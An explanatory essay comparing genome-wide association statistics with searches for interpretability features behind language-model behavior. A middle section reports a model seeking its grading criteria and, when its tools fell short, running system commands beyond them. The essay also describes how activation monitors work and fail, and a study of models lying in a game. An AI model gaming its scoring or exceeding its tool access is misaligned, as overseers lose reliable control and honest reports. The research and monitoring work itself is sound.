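# What Genome-Wide Association Studies Teach About Finding the Internal Features Behind AI Model Behavior

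## Two searches: variants behind traits, features behind behaviors

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) searches human DNA for places where differences between people go along with differences in a trait, such as height, cholesterol level or a diagnosis of migraine. Geneticists measure hundreds of thousands to millions of places in the DNA of many thousands of people, then run a separate statistical test for each place. The method is about twenty years old. Some reviewers date it to a 2005 study by Klein and colleagues and others to 2007, when the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium published the work that set off the field's rapid growth, as *Twenty years of genome-wide association studies* (2025) recounts.

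Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings, have begun to run a similar search. Their tools split a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of parts, called features, and they look for the features that accompany a behavior they care about, such as deception or reckless use of a computer. In both fields there are far too many candidates to examine one by one, so researchers have to rely on statistics or on some rule for narrowing the list.

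### From a variant to a p-value

The human genome is a sequence of about 3.2 billion chemical letters (A, C, G and T), and each person carries two copies of it, one from each parent. At most positions, nearly everyone has the same letter. Geneticists call a position a single-nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, if people differ there and the rarer letter makes up more than 1% of the copies in the population. "Variant" means a SNP from here on. Humans have more than 10 million SNPs. According to *GWAS 1* (Pirinen, 2019), a set of lecture notes from the University of Helsinki, a DNA chip can measure a fixed set of 500,000 to 1,000,000 of them for less than 50 euros a person, and this low price was the main thing that made GWAS possible.

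Everyone has two copies of the genome, so a person can have 0, 1 or 2 copies of a variant's rarer letter. Pirinen works through the example of rs429358, a variant on chromosome 19 where the letter is either T or C. Among 99 Finns in a public reference collection, 66 had no C, 29 had one and 4 had two. That makes 37 Cs among 198 copies, or 18.7%. For the statistics that follow, the variant is a column of 99 numbers, each 0, 1 or 2.

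The trait is a second column. It can hold anything we can measure or observe in a person, either a quantity, such as body-mass index, or a yes-or-no property, such as having migraine. In 2015 Locke and colleagues combined 125 studies, with a total of 339,000 people, and found 97 regions of the genome convincingly linked to body-mass index. A year later Gormley and colleagues compared 60,000 people with migraine to 315,000 people without a known history of it, and found 38 regions linked to migraine.

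The test itself is a regression, which fits a simple equation to the data:

$$\text{trait} = \text{constant} + \text{effect} \times \text{copies} + \text{covariates}$$

Covariates are other facts about each person that might influence the trait. *Personalized polygenic profiling based on the genetic architecture of lipid metabolism* (2026), a GWAS of blood fats in the Russian population, used age, sex, body-mass index and ten numbers per person that summarize ancestry. The computer calculates the constant, the effect and a weight for each covariate that bring the equation's predictions as close as possible to the measured traits. It records the result and fits the equation again for the next variant, a million times if necessary. For yes-or-no traits, geneticists use logistic regression, in which the right-hand side of the equation predicts the logarithm of the odds of having the condition.

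Two results matter for each variant. The first is the effect size, the expected change in the trait for each extra copy of the letter among people with the same covariates. *Genome‐wide association analysis identifies APOE as a mitophagy modifier*, a 2025 study of brain tissue from people with Lewy body disease, reports effects as the change in the level of a protein marker per extra copy of the rarer letter. If a hypothetical variant had an estimated effect of 0.2 units on body-mass index, people with two copies would average 0.4 units higher than people with none.

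The other result is the p-value, which is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the variant had no link with the trait. Every estimate has a margin of error because the study covers only a sample of people. If the standard error in the invented example is 0.05, the estimate of 0.2 units is four standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far out about 6 times in 100,000, so the p-value is 0.00006. This is not the probability that the finding is false, which also depends on how many variants have real effects. The p-value does not measure importance either, since with four times as many people the standard error would halve and the same 0.2 units would have a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵.

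A finished GWAS is a long table with one line for each variant, recording its association with the trait. A small p-value does not show whether the variant itself affects the trait or is only correlated with something that does. But a person's genome hardly changes over a lifetime, so the trait cannot have altered the variant (cancer, as Pirinen notes, is an important exception). A study finding that coffee drinkers sleep badly lacks this protection, since poor sleep may lead people to drink coffee.

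### From internal activity to a feature

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model holds a long list of numbers for that token, called activations. Each layer contains thousands of simple units called neurons, and each neuron produces a single number that is large for some inputs and near zero for others. The layer adds the neurons' output to a running list of numbers, called the "residual stream", and passes it on to the next layer.

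Treating each neuron as a variant and looking for neurons that go along with a behavior is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as interpretability researchers found when they started from neurons. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that a network has use for many more concepts than it has neurons, so training spreads each concept over several neurons and gives each neuron a part in several concepts. A 2026 guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with three neurons: 1 and 2 together might stand for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread". A thousand neurons offer almost 500,000 such pairs, but activity in neuron 1 alone could mean either "cat" or "chair". The scheme can work only if few concepts are active at once, because "cat" and "chair" together switch on all three neurons and so also look like "bread".

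The sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds on that condition. It is a second, smaller network, and it has two halves. The encoder takes the model's activations at one layer, a list *x*, and turns them into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The decoder tries to rebuild *x* from the longer list. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity as small as possible on average, in the form given by Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*:

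$$\|x - f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x))\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f_{\text{enc}}(x)\|_1$$

The part before the plus sign is the squared error of the rebuilt list. The part after it adds up the sizes of the numbers in the long list and multiplies the sum by λ, a penalty that the researcher sets. With λ at zero, the SAE could use its whole long list for every token without separating the activations into distinct parts. As λ rises, fewer entries are active at a time and the rebuilt list becomes less accurate. Each entry in the long list is a feature. It has a strength on every token and a direction, the pattern that the decoder adds to the rebuilt list when the feature is active. A trained SAE's full set of features is its dictionary. Enkhbayar used a dictionary of 32,768 features for a single layer of Pythia-70M, a very small open language model.

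Features have no names when training ends, so researchers, or other AI models working for them, look at the texts on which a feature is most active and choose a label such as "security bypass". The label summarizes those examples and can be wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature labeled "God" might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God, and different teams that mapped the same model reported different results. In genetics, by contrast, two laboratories that measure the variant rs429358 in the same person should get the same count.

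Several researchers have recently questioned whether SAEs are necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata notes that the exact shares depend on how one defines "one job". In a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that neurons are active on few inputs and that short descriptions fit them well.

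Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to a question about password cracking and to a question about the Bible. In both cases it pushes the model toward "John", which links the seemingly unrelated topics, since John the Ripper is a password cracker and John is the name of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Their second piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

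A search for the causes of a behavior could therefore use the same regression on either neurons or SAE features. Neurons have the advantage of being part of the network itself, so two teams studying the same model start with the same list of candidates. Features have been the more common choice, and Anthropic used them in its search on Claude Mythos Preview.

### Probes, ablation and steering

Researchers who already know which concept they want can skip the dictionary and train a probe. They collect the model's activations on texts with and without some property, then fit a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the activations with a cutoff, to tell the two groups apart. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten, a model has three neurons whose average activity on texts about cats is 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those three numbers define a direction, and new activity in that direction is treated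 as a sign of cats.

A probe needs labeled data and covers only the concept in those labels. An SAE supplies thousands of features without labels, but someone then has to find out which ones matter for a given behavior. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a correlation between a feature and a behavior doesn't show that the model uses the feature to produce that behavior.

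To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers intervene on it. In ablation, they remove a feature or neuron, or hold it at a neutral value, and run the model again on the same input. If the behavior becomes rarer, the part they removed was helping to produce it. In steering, they add some multiple of a feature's direction to the running list of activations while the model is writing, often at every token, and compare what the model writes with and without it. They can also subtract the direction. Researchers choose the strength, and too much can make the model incoherent, so when steering changes a behavior, they need to check that the model still works normally otherwise.

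### One feature search from start to finish

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it offered only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. During post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, Anthropic searched the model's internal activity for signs of trouble. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the procedure and says the company had not used it at this scale before.

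Reading what a model writes is the simpler way to catch bad behavior, but the case for also looking inside the model has grown stronger because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The search began with an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic's researchers had listed concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behavior, distress, awareness of being under evaluation, and reward hacking (getting a good score by a trick instead of doing the task). To find features for these concepts, an automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. A feature that is active on one text and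 inactive on the other is a candidate for the concept. The researchers also added some features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

Anthropic then periodically sampled transcripts from post-training, each a record of one attempt by the model at a task. A feature has a separate strength on each token, and a transcript can contain thousands of tokens, so the researchers kept only the feature's maximum strength in each transcript. They flagged the transcript if this maximum fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, a reference collection that shows how strong the feature usually gets.

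A cutoff of this kind fixes how often each feature raises an alarm on ordinary transcripts. If the transcripts resemble the calibration set, about one in a hundred will exceed the cutoff for any given feature, whether or not anything bad happened in them. Monitoring more features flags more transcripts. If 50 features varied independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the cutoff for at least one.

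Much of the work therefore came after the transcripts were flagged. A Claude-based pipeline sorted them into clusters and removed those in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading a text about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. Anthropic filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behavior, and its researchers read the worst of them.

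Three of the episodes they found illustrate the results. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer's files for information about how its task would be scored. It found the grading criteria. In another, the model was working on a task in a web browser and concluded that its tools were not enough. It opened the application finder and ran system commands from there, with features for "security bypass" and "snooping and stealthy investigation" active. The third case is less clear-cut. The task involved deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. This was a valid solution, and a grader who looked only at the result would have had no reason to examine the transcript further. But as the model worked toward the solution, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active.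 Anthropic was concerned that rewarding an action the model represents as wrong might teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

Anthropic presents the episodes as case studies and as evidence that such monitoring can be useful in training, and they support that claim. Because they are a selection, they don't show what share of the flags revealed no problem or how many bad transcripts went unflagged. The company fixed some of the training problems it found but never trained the model directly on the feature activations. In separate work on the same model, it steered features to test their influence on destructive actions.

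### How the two searches line up

The monitoring of Mythos Preview runs in the opposite direction from a GWAS. Geneticists start with a trait that they have measured in everyone and look for variants. Anthropic started with features whose meaning it had some reason to trust and looked for transcripts. To turn the monitoring into an association study, researchers would have to give every transcript a score for some behavior, flagged or not, and then fit one equation for each feature in the dictionary:

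$$\text{behavior score} = \text{constant} + \text{effect} \times \text{activation} + \text{covariates}$$

The activation here is one number per transcript, such as the maximum, which Anthropic used, and the covariates might record the type of task in the prompt. The table matches each part of one search with its counterpart in the other. A match is close if the two parts have the same statistical role and a geneticist's method would need little change. It is loose if they differ in a way that could affect the result.

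| In a GWAS | In a search through a model | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Variant (0, 1 or 2 copies) | Feature (strength of activation) | Loose |
| Person | Transcript | Close |
| Trait | Behavior score | Close |
| Ancestry | Type of prompt | Close |
| Cohort (the people in one study) | Prompt set (the prompts in one study) | Loose |

Others have already drawn parts of this comparison. Enkhbayar addresses the problem of testing many features at once. Someone who checks 32,000 features for a link with positive or negative sentiment may find hundreds that seem linked, but most of these may be false positives unless they correct for the number of tests. He points out that genomics and neuroscience face the same problem, and borrows a statistical method called knockoffs to deal with it.

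*Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (Tan, 2024) uses genetics for a different purpose. It compares studying a network's mechanisms in detail for AI safety to trying to cure diseases by understanding every gene in the human genome. Tan grants that this approach is very powerful when it succeeds and has led to treatments for many diseases, but other diseases remain hard to treat even though we know the genome. Tan prefers something closer to trying treatments and learning from what helps, as people did with inoculation long before Robert Koch and the germ theory of disease.

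This argument is about where a researcher's time does the most good, not whether a particular link between a feature and a behavior is real. A GWAS also doesn't fit neatly into Tan's contrast, because researchers can run one across the whole genome without understanding any of its genes.

Two of the largest interpretability teams have since moved some way toward Tan's position on usefulness. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). A year later Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, away from fully decomposing networks and toward work that could help within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring internal activations.

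## Why early single-gene claims failed, and the risk of choosing features by name

Anthropic's researchers began their search on Claude Mythos Preview with a list of worrying concepts, then looked for features that matched them. Before GWAS, geneticists worked in much the same order. They started from an idea about a disease's biology, picked a gene that fitted it and tested that gene alone. Most of the links they reported were either wrong or too weak to replicate reliably.

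### The candidate-gene era

Geneticists call this a candidate-gene study, and depression is the best-documented example. Psychiatrists suspected that serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers, played a part in depression, so geneticists studied SLC6A4, the gene for the protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells. A stretch of DNA beside this gene comes in a short and a long version. Some teams tested whether people with the short version had more depression, and others tested whether stressful events harmed them more. They typically reported a link if the p-value was below 0.05. Samples were small. Among 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 that tested a candidate gene together with an environmental influence, the median sample was 345 people.

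Testing one gene at a time was reasonable when no laboratory could measure a million variants cheaply. But the field had no shared standards for analysis, as *Association Claims in the Sequencing Era* points out, and it was easy to find a plausible story for why a gene might matter. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013 geneticists had tested almost 200 genes for depression, with little agreement between groups.

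Hirschhorn and colleagues (2002) made the first broad count of failures across all common diseases in *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies*. They found more than 600 reported links between a common variant and a disease. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only 6 held up consistently. According to *Genetics in psychiatry*, this meant that at least 75% of the follow-up studies were positive. One of the six was the link between the gene APOE and Alzheimer's disease.

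Some of the other 160 may still have been real. Well over half were found again at least once. That is weak evidence on its own, since a false link with ten follow-ups has a 40% chance of passing p < 0.05 in at least one. But real links with small effects can easily fail the 75% standard. If each follow-up has a 20% chance of detecting a real link, the chance that at least three out of four succeed is below 3%. A later analysis pooled the follow-up studies for 25 of the associations and supported 8 of them, mostly with very modest effects.

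Pooling is limited to the studies that researchers chose to publish. In the 103 gene-and-environment studies, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate earlier findings. By 2013, pooled analyses had supported a link to depression for 7 of 26 genes.

In 2019 geneticists tested the depression candidates in far larger samples than any candidate-gene study had used. They chose the 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten studies, registered their analysis in advance and used data from between 62,138 and 443,264 people, depending on the measure of depression. For 16 of the genes, earlier research had focused mostly on one variant. Only one of those variants, in the gene COMT, passed a lenient significance threshold of about 0.003, and only for one of eight measures. Each copy of the variant changed the severity score by less than 2%.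 The serotonin variant's smallest p-value across seven measures was 0.138, and the study found no variant that made trauma or poverty more harmful. Five of the seven genes that pooling had supported were among those tested, and none of the five passed.

As a set, the 18 genes had no stronger links with depression than other genes did. One gene, DRD2, passed a test that combined all its common variants, but only in one of the two datasets. The same data showed that childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 66%, even though defenders of the candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. The team also ran simulations in which coin tosses replaced half the diagnoses and half the trauma reports. Even then, the study would almost certainly have detected effects as large as the small studies would have needed to detect them.

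### The chance that a positive result is true

A short calculation explains why so many findings failed. Suppose geneticists test 100,000 candidate variants, of which one in 1,000 has a real link with the disease. This share is the prior. The studies have a power of 0.2, which means that they detect a real link 20% of the time. They therefore find 20 of the 100 real links. Among the 99,900 variants without a link, 5% pass the threshold of 0.05 by chance, which adds 4,995 false findings. Only 20 of the 5,015 positive results are true, or 0.4%. In general:

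$$\text{chance true} = \frac{\text{prior} \times \text{power}}{\text{prior} \times \text{power} + (1 - \text{prior}) \times \text{threshold}}$$

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives the same formula in terms of odds, and *Assessing the Probability that a Finding Is Genuine* derives it from Bayes' rule for genetic studies. Real effects differ in size, so the power in the formula has to be an average over the sizes they might have.

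GWAS researchers use a significance threshold of 5×10⁻⁸, which accounts for about a million separate tests. With the same prior and power, there would be an average of 0.005 false findings alongside the 20 true ones, and the chance that a positive result is true would rise above 99.9%.

But a study that detects an effect 20% of the time at a threshold of 0.05 needs about 17 times as many people to keep that power at 5×10⁻⁸. With their old samples, the geneticists would detect almost nothing at the stricter threshold, and a rare hit would still have only about a 13% chance of being true.

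Ioannidis considers schizophrenia and assumes that ten of 100,000 variants are truly linked to the disease, and that a study has a generous 60% chance of detecting each one. A link that just passes the 0.05 significance threshold then has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being real. He also accounts for bias, the share of analyses that researchers report as positive when they should have been negative, for example after trying several definitions of the disease. A bias of 10% lowers the chance to 4.4 in 10,000.

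Candidate-gene researchers would have objected to a prior of one in 1,000, since they had chosen their genes for good biological reasons. The 2019 result suggests that, for depression, those reasons did little or nothing to raise the odds that a chosen gene was associated with the illness. Many variants contribute to depression, each with a very small effect. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review of studies on genes and exercise, argues that this makes a large, repeatable effect from any single common variant unlikely from the start.

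### Neurons named for knowledge

An interpretability researcher who picks a feature because its label matches a behavior takes a similar shortcut. A long dispute over "knowledge neurons" shows that a name can imply more than the evidence supports, even when researchers found the neurons through a systematic search.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". To score each neuron, they raised its activity from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded. They kept neurons that scored high across most phrasings of a fact, and adjusted the cutoff until the average was between two and five neurons per fact. The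 final average of about four therefore partly reflects this adjustment.

Setting these neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen for being very active had almost no effect. Facts of different kinds, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost no neurons. Dai and colleagues called the work preliminary, but it encouraged the view that a model stores a fact in a few neurons, where an engineer could edit it.

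Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. For the choice between "those horses" and "that horses", it found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. These results were as localized as those for facts, and the neurons were in the same upper layers. Because the search also finds a few neurons for a rule of grammar, its success on facts does not show that the neurons store factual knowledge. Switching off the plural neuron also made the word "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it more often goes with plurals, so the neuron seemed to track which words tend to occur together.

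Niu and colleagues also checked whether the edits changed the model's answer. For grammar, at most 5.2% of choices flipped. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which edits succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. These results are compatible with the original numbers. If the right answer has a probability of 0.9, a 29% cut leaves it at 0.64, still ahead of every alternative. The dispute is partly over whether shifting a probability is enough to justify the word "knowledge".

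Later work has narrowed the claim. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) found that many facts have no fixed set of neurons, and proposed that the neurons involved depend on the question. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) attributes the weak effects to facts being spread over many neurons, and reports that SAE features work better as units of study. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) repeated Dai's search on 20 prompts in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The search selected eight neurons for at least 16 of the 20 prompts each, regardless of the fact. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, whereas one would expect it to fall if those neurons stored the fact. Balogh leaves open whether the same holds for BERT.

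Some newer evidence favors single neurons. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond consistently to one person or place, whatever the prompt asks about it. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the sign of one such neuron's activity made the model much worse at recalling facts about Barack Obama but hardly changed its recall of facts about Donald Trump. The neurons for 131 of 200 well-known names passed a test of this kind.

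Yona and colleagues then replaced the name in a question with "X" and switched on the matching neuron. On questions that the model could already answer with the name present, a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they switched on a neuron for someone else. They chose how strongly to activate the neuron separately for each name, which may have inflated the result, and the evidence was weaker in the six other models they tried. These controls still support the claim that one neuron can give a model access to what it has learned about a person, but they don't revive the earlier idea that each fact has its own neurons.

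Similar problems have arisen with "hallucination neurons", a name closer to safety research. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) retested a report that a few neurons detect and control hallucination, the production of false statements. In the open model Gemma 3 4B, a probe using only four to nine neurons distinguished wrong answers from right ones very well for biomedical questions, but only slightly better than chance for general web questions.

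The chosen neurons gave little control over the model's accuracy. Suppressing them lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The effect was statistically significant, but anyone relying on the name "hallucination neurons" would expect accuracy to rise.

### How far to trust a label

In these disputes, researchers looked for neurons that matched a concept and named the neurons after it. Researchers usually label SAE features after finding them, using the texts on which each feature is most active, but this method has problems too.

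*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning that a unit can appear to mean different things in different collections of text. For one unit in BERT's last layer, the sentences from the website Quora that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of coats and briefcases. Across four collections of text, a unit had an average of 2.5 different apparent meanings.

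The researchers ran the same exercise on random directions. Annotators agreed there was a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for these directions, 80% of those for real units and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Because BERT places similar sentences close together, the top sentences for almost any direction have something in common. A convincing set of examples is therefore poor evidence that a direction means anything. The real units were entries in the layer's output, so the exact numbers may not apply to SAE features or to the neurons inside a layer that Cammarata found to be mostly clean.

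*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a check now used in automated labeling. One language model describes a feature based on the examples that activate it most, and another uses that description to predict how active the feature will be on new text. A second test generates new texts from the description and checks whether they activate the feature. This can reveal that a feature misses most examples of its supposed concept.

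*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studied SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. Some features had clear meanings on their top examples but failed to activate when the researchers rephrased the text without changing its meaning. The failures were concentrated in rare features, which is a concern for safety work because features for sabotage or deception are likely to be rare in ordinary text.

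Both checks concern the input texts that activate a feature. A feature can pass both and still have little influence on what the model writes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats every description as a hypothesis and recommends separate tests of what activates a feature and what it contributes to the output. Even if steering a feature changes the sentiment of a text, the model may not use that feature to judge sentiment.

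In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested features chosen by name while models were lying. The models played a party game in which a player with a secret role does better by lying about it, and all 38 lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only one of the expected features, labeled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. The researchers also turned more than 100 deception-related features up and down in Llama 3.3 70B. None of these changes stopped the lying, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

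One explanation is that the labels described texts about deception, and a model may use different features to read about lies than to tell them. Another is that several features support lying together, so changing one makes little difference. The study can't show which explanation is right because it was small, with as few as two trials for some models, and tested the labels in only one kind of game.

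Researchers can also choose features by their effects instead of their labels. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) gave a model a secret key and counted a response as deceptive if the model did not reveal it. The researchers strengthened or reversed features one at a time and kept those that flipped the response, which gave them 112 "deception features". This name is at least based on something the features did. But strong steering can flip a response for reasons unrelated to deception, and testing many features on many prompts makes it more likely that some will pass by chance.

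### What a label is worth

A good objection to the comparison with candidate genes is that a feature's label should be a better guide than a candidate gene's biological story. The label summarizes what activates the feature in the same model whose behavior is being studied. The biological story depended on many steps, from a variant to a protein, to brain chemistry, to a person's mood, and any of them could fail.

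Some evidence supports this. When researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, some features reappear and others do not. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that a language model could tell these stable and unstable features apart with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. Descriptions of unstable features often mentioned word fragments, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases. So the text of a label carries information about the feature, though this experiment did not test whether it predicts an effect on behavior.

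Suppose, then, that one in ten features chosen by name really affects the behavior in question. With a power of 0.2, the formula gives:

| Threshold | Chance true, prior 1/1000 | Chance true, prior 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 31% |
| 0.001 | 17% | 96% |
| 5×10⁻⁸ | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

The higher prior makes a large difference, but at a significance threshold of 0.05, most positive results would still be false. Bias makes this worse, because a researcher who can choose among layers, steering strengths and ways of scoring the behavior has many chances to turn a negative result into a positive one. Setting Ioannidis's bias term to 10% lowers the share of positive results that are true from 31% to 18%.

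Nobody seems to have measured the prior for named features. The test by DeLeeuw and colleagues comes closest. If their 100 or so features had been independent trials, each certain to detect an effect if one existed, finding no effects would suggest a prior below about 3%. But many of the features had overlapping labels, so they were not independent, and all concerned one behavior.

A proper measurement would resemble the 2019 study of depression genes. Researchers would list a range of behaviors, choose features for each by label alone, and fix the test in advance. They would then steer each feature on new prompts, and do the same with random features from the same layer that are active about as often. Steering in any direction disturbs a model, so the random features' success rate would show how many hits to expect when features aren't chosen by label. With a power of 0.8 and a true false-positive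 rate of 0.001, about 24 of 300 named features would pass if the prior is 1/10, and probably one or none if it is 1/1000, so a few hundred features would be enough to distinguish the two.

The lesson of the candidate genes also applies to AI models, in a milder form. Geneticists had good reason to abandon their favorite genes for depression, but a label is still a sensible way to decide which features to test first. A label doesn't justify a threshold of 0.05, even with a generous prior of 1/10, and a threshold of 0.001 is defensible only if the prior really is that high. Larger samples are also much easier to get with AI models, because a researcher who needs 17 times as much data can often run the model on more prompts, while a geneticist has to recruit more people.

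## Testing every feature at once: thresholds and what counts as chance

After candidate-gene studies failed, geneticists stopped guessing which genes mattered and tested every variant they could measure. A full scan doesn't depend on anyone's theory of the disease. It also makes the number of tests known, which researchers need to correct for chance findings. No one can say how many genes psychiatrists tried and dropped before they reported a link with depression. A researcher who browses a model's features until one looks relevant has the same problem, which testing every feature in the dictionary avoids.

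### From 0.05 to 5×10⁻⁸

At a threshold of 0.05, a scan of a million variants with no link to the trait would produce about 50,000 false findings. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-8}$$

The whole scan now produces at most 0.05 false findings on average, so the chance of even one is at most 5%. This holds even if the tests are correlated. The million is an estimate. Because people tend to inherit neighboring variants together, testing all 10 million or more common variants amounts to roughly a million independent tests. Human genomes are similar enough in this respect that geneticists can use one threshold in almost every study.

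For an SAE with 32,768 features, a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 1,640 false findings if no feature were linked to the behavior. The corrected threshold is 0.05 / 32,768, or about 1.5×10⁻⁶. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so they have to recalculate the threshold for each size. OpenAI has used a dictionary of 2.1 million features, which would need a threshold of 2.4×10⁻⁸, stricter than the one for the human genome. Testing the same dictionary against ten behaviors multiplies the number of tests by ten.

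The stricter threshold is practical. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at a threshold of 0.05 needs about four times as much data to have the same chance at a threshold of 1.5×10⁻⁶.

The Bonferroni correction guards against even a single false finding. That is more caution than researchers need if they plan to check each finding by steering anyway, and they may prefer to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among those they report. The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. Researchers choose an acceptable rate *q*, such as 10%, and sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. They look for the largest rank *k* at which

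$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times q$$

and report the *k* features with the smallest p-values. Suppose *k* turns out to be 200 in a dictionary of 32,768. The cutoff is then 200 / 32,768 × 0.1, or about 0.0006, which is 400 times as lenient as the Bonferroni threshold. Chance alone would carry about 20 features past this cutoff, and 20 is 10% of 200.

The 10% is an average over many studies. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) warns that this average can mislead when tests are correlated. Most studies may then report nothing, while in the few that report findings, far more than 10% of those findings are false.

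### Knockoffs, from Crohn's disease to film reviews

Each p-value so far comes from testing one feature at a time, so a feature can pass just because it is correlated with another one that matters. An alternative is to put all the features into a single regression, but its p-values can be badly wrong when there are many variables. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 200 variables and 500 observations. A variable with no effect had a p-value below 0.001 in 1.5% to 2.3% of the simulations, instead of the expected 0.1%.

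Their method, called model-X knockoffs, avoids p-values by comparing each variable with an artificial copy of itself:

1. Make a copy of every variable without looking at the trait. The copies must have the same correlations as the originals, so that swapping any variable with its copy would leave the statistical pattern of the data unchanged.
2. Fit one regression to the originals and the copies together, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero.
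3. For each variable, take the size of the original's weight and subtract the size of the copy's weight. The result is *W*.
4. Find the smallest cutoff *t* that satisfies the condition below, and select every variable whose *W* is at least *t*.

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of variables with } W \le -t}{\text{number of variables with } W \ge t} \le q$$

In this method, a variable is null if it adds no information about the trait beyond what the other variables provide. A null variable and its copy are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to get the larger weight, and *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. Real effects tend to make *W* positive. Large negative values therefore come mostly from null variables, and about as many null variables should have large positive values. The number of large negative values is thus an estimate of the number of false findings among the large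 positive ones.

Candès and colleagues tried this on data from the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium's 2007 study of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The data covered 377,749 variants in 1,917 patients and 2,996 healthy people. Many variants were too similar to tell apart, so the researchers grouped them into 71,145 clusters and tested one variant from each. With a target rate of 10%, they found 18 clusters on average. The original analysis, which aimed for a similar rate, found 9.

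Candès and colleagues reported an average because the copies are random, so each run gives a different list. In ten runs, the method selected 38 clusters at least once, but only 5 of them every time and 11 only once. About 11 of the 18 clusters in an average run matched or lay close to regions found in a 2010 study with ten times as many people. Some of the other seven may be real, but this comparison doesn't confirm that only 10% were false. Better evidence comes from simulations in which they kept the real genetic data and invented a disease that depended on 60 known variants. The false discovery rate stayed under control in these simulations.

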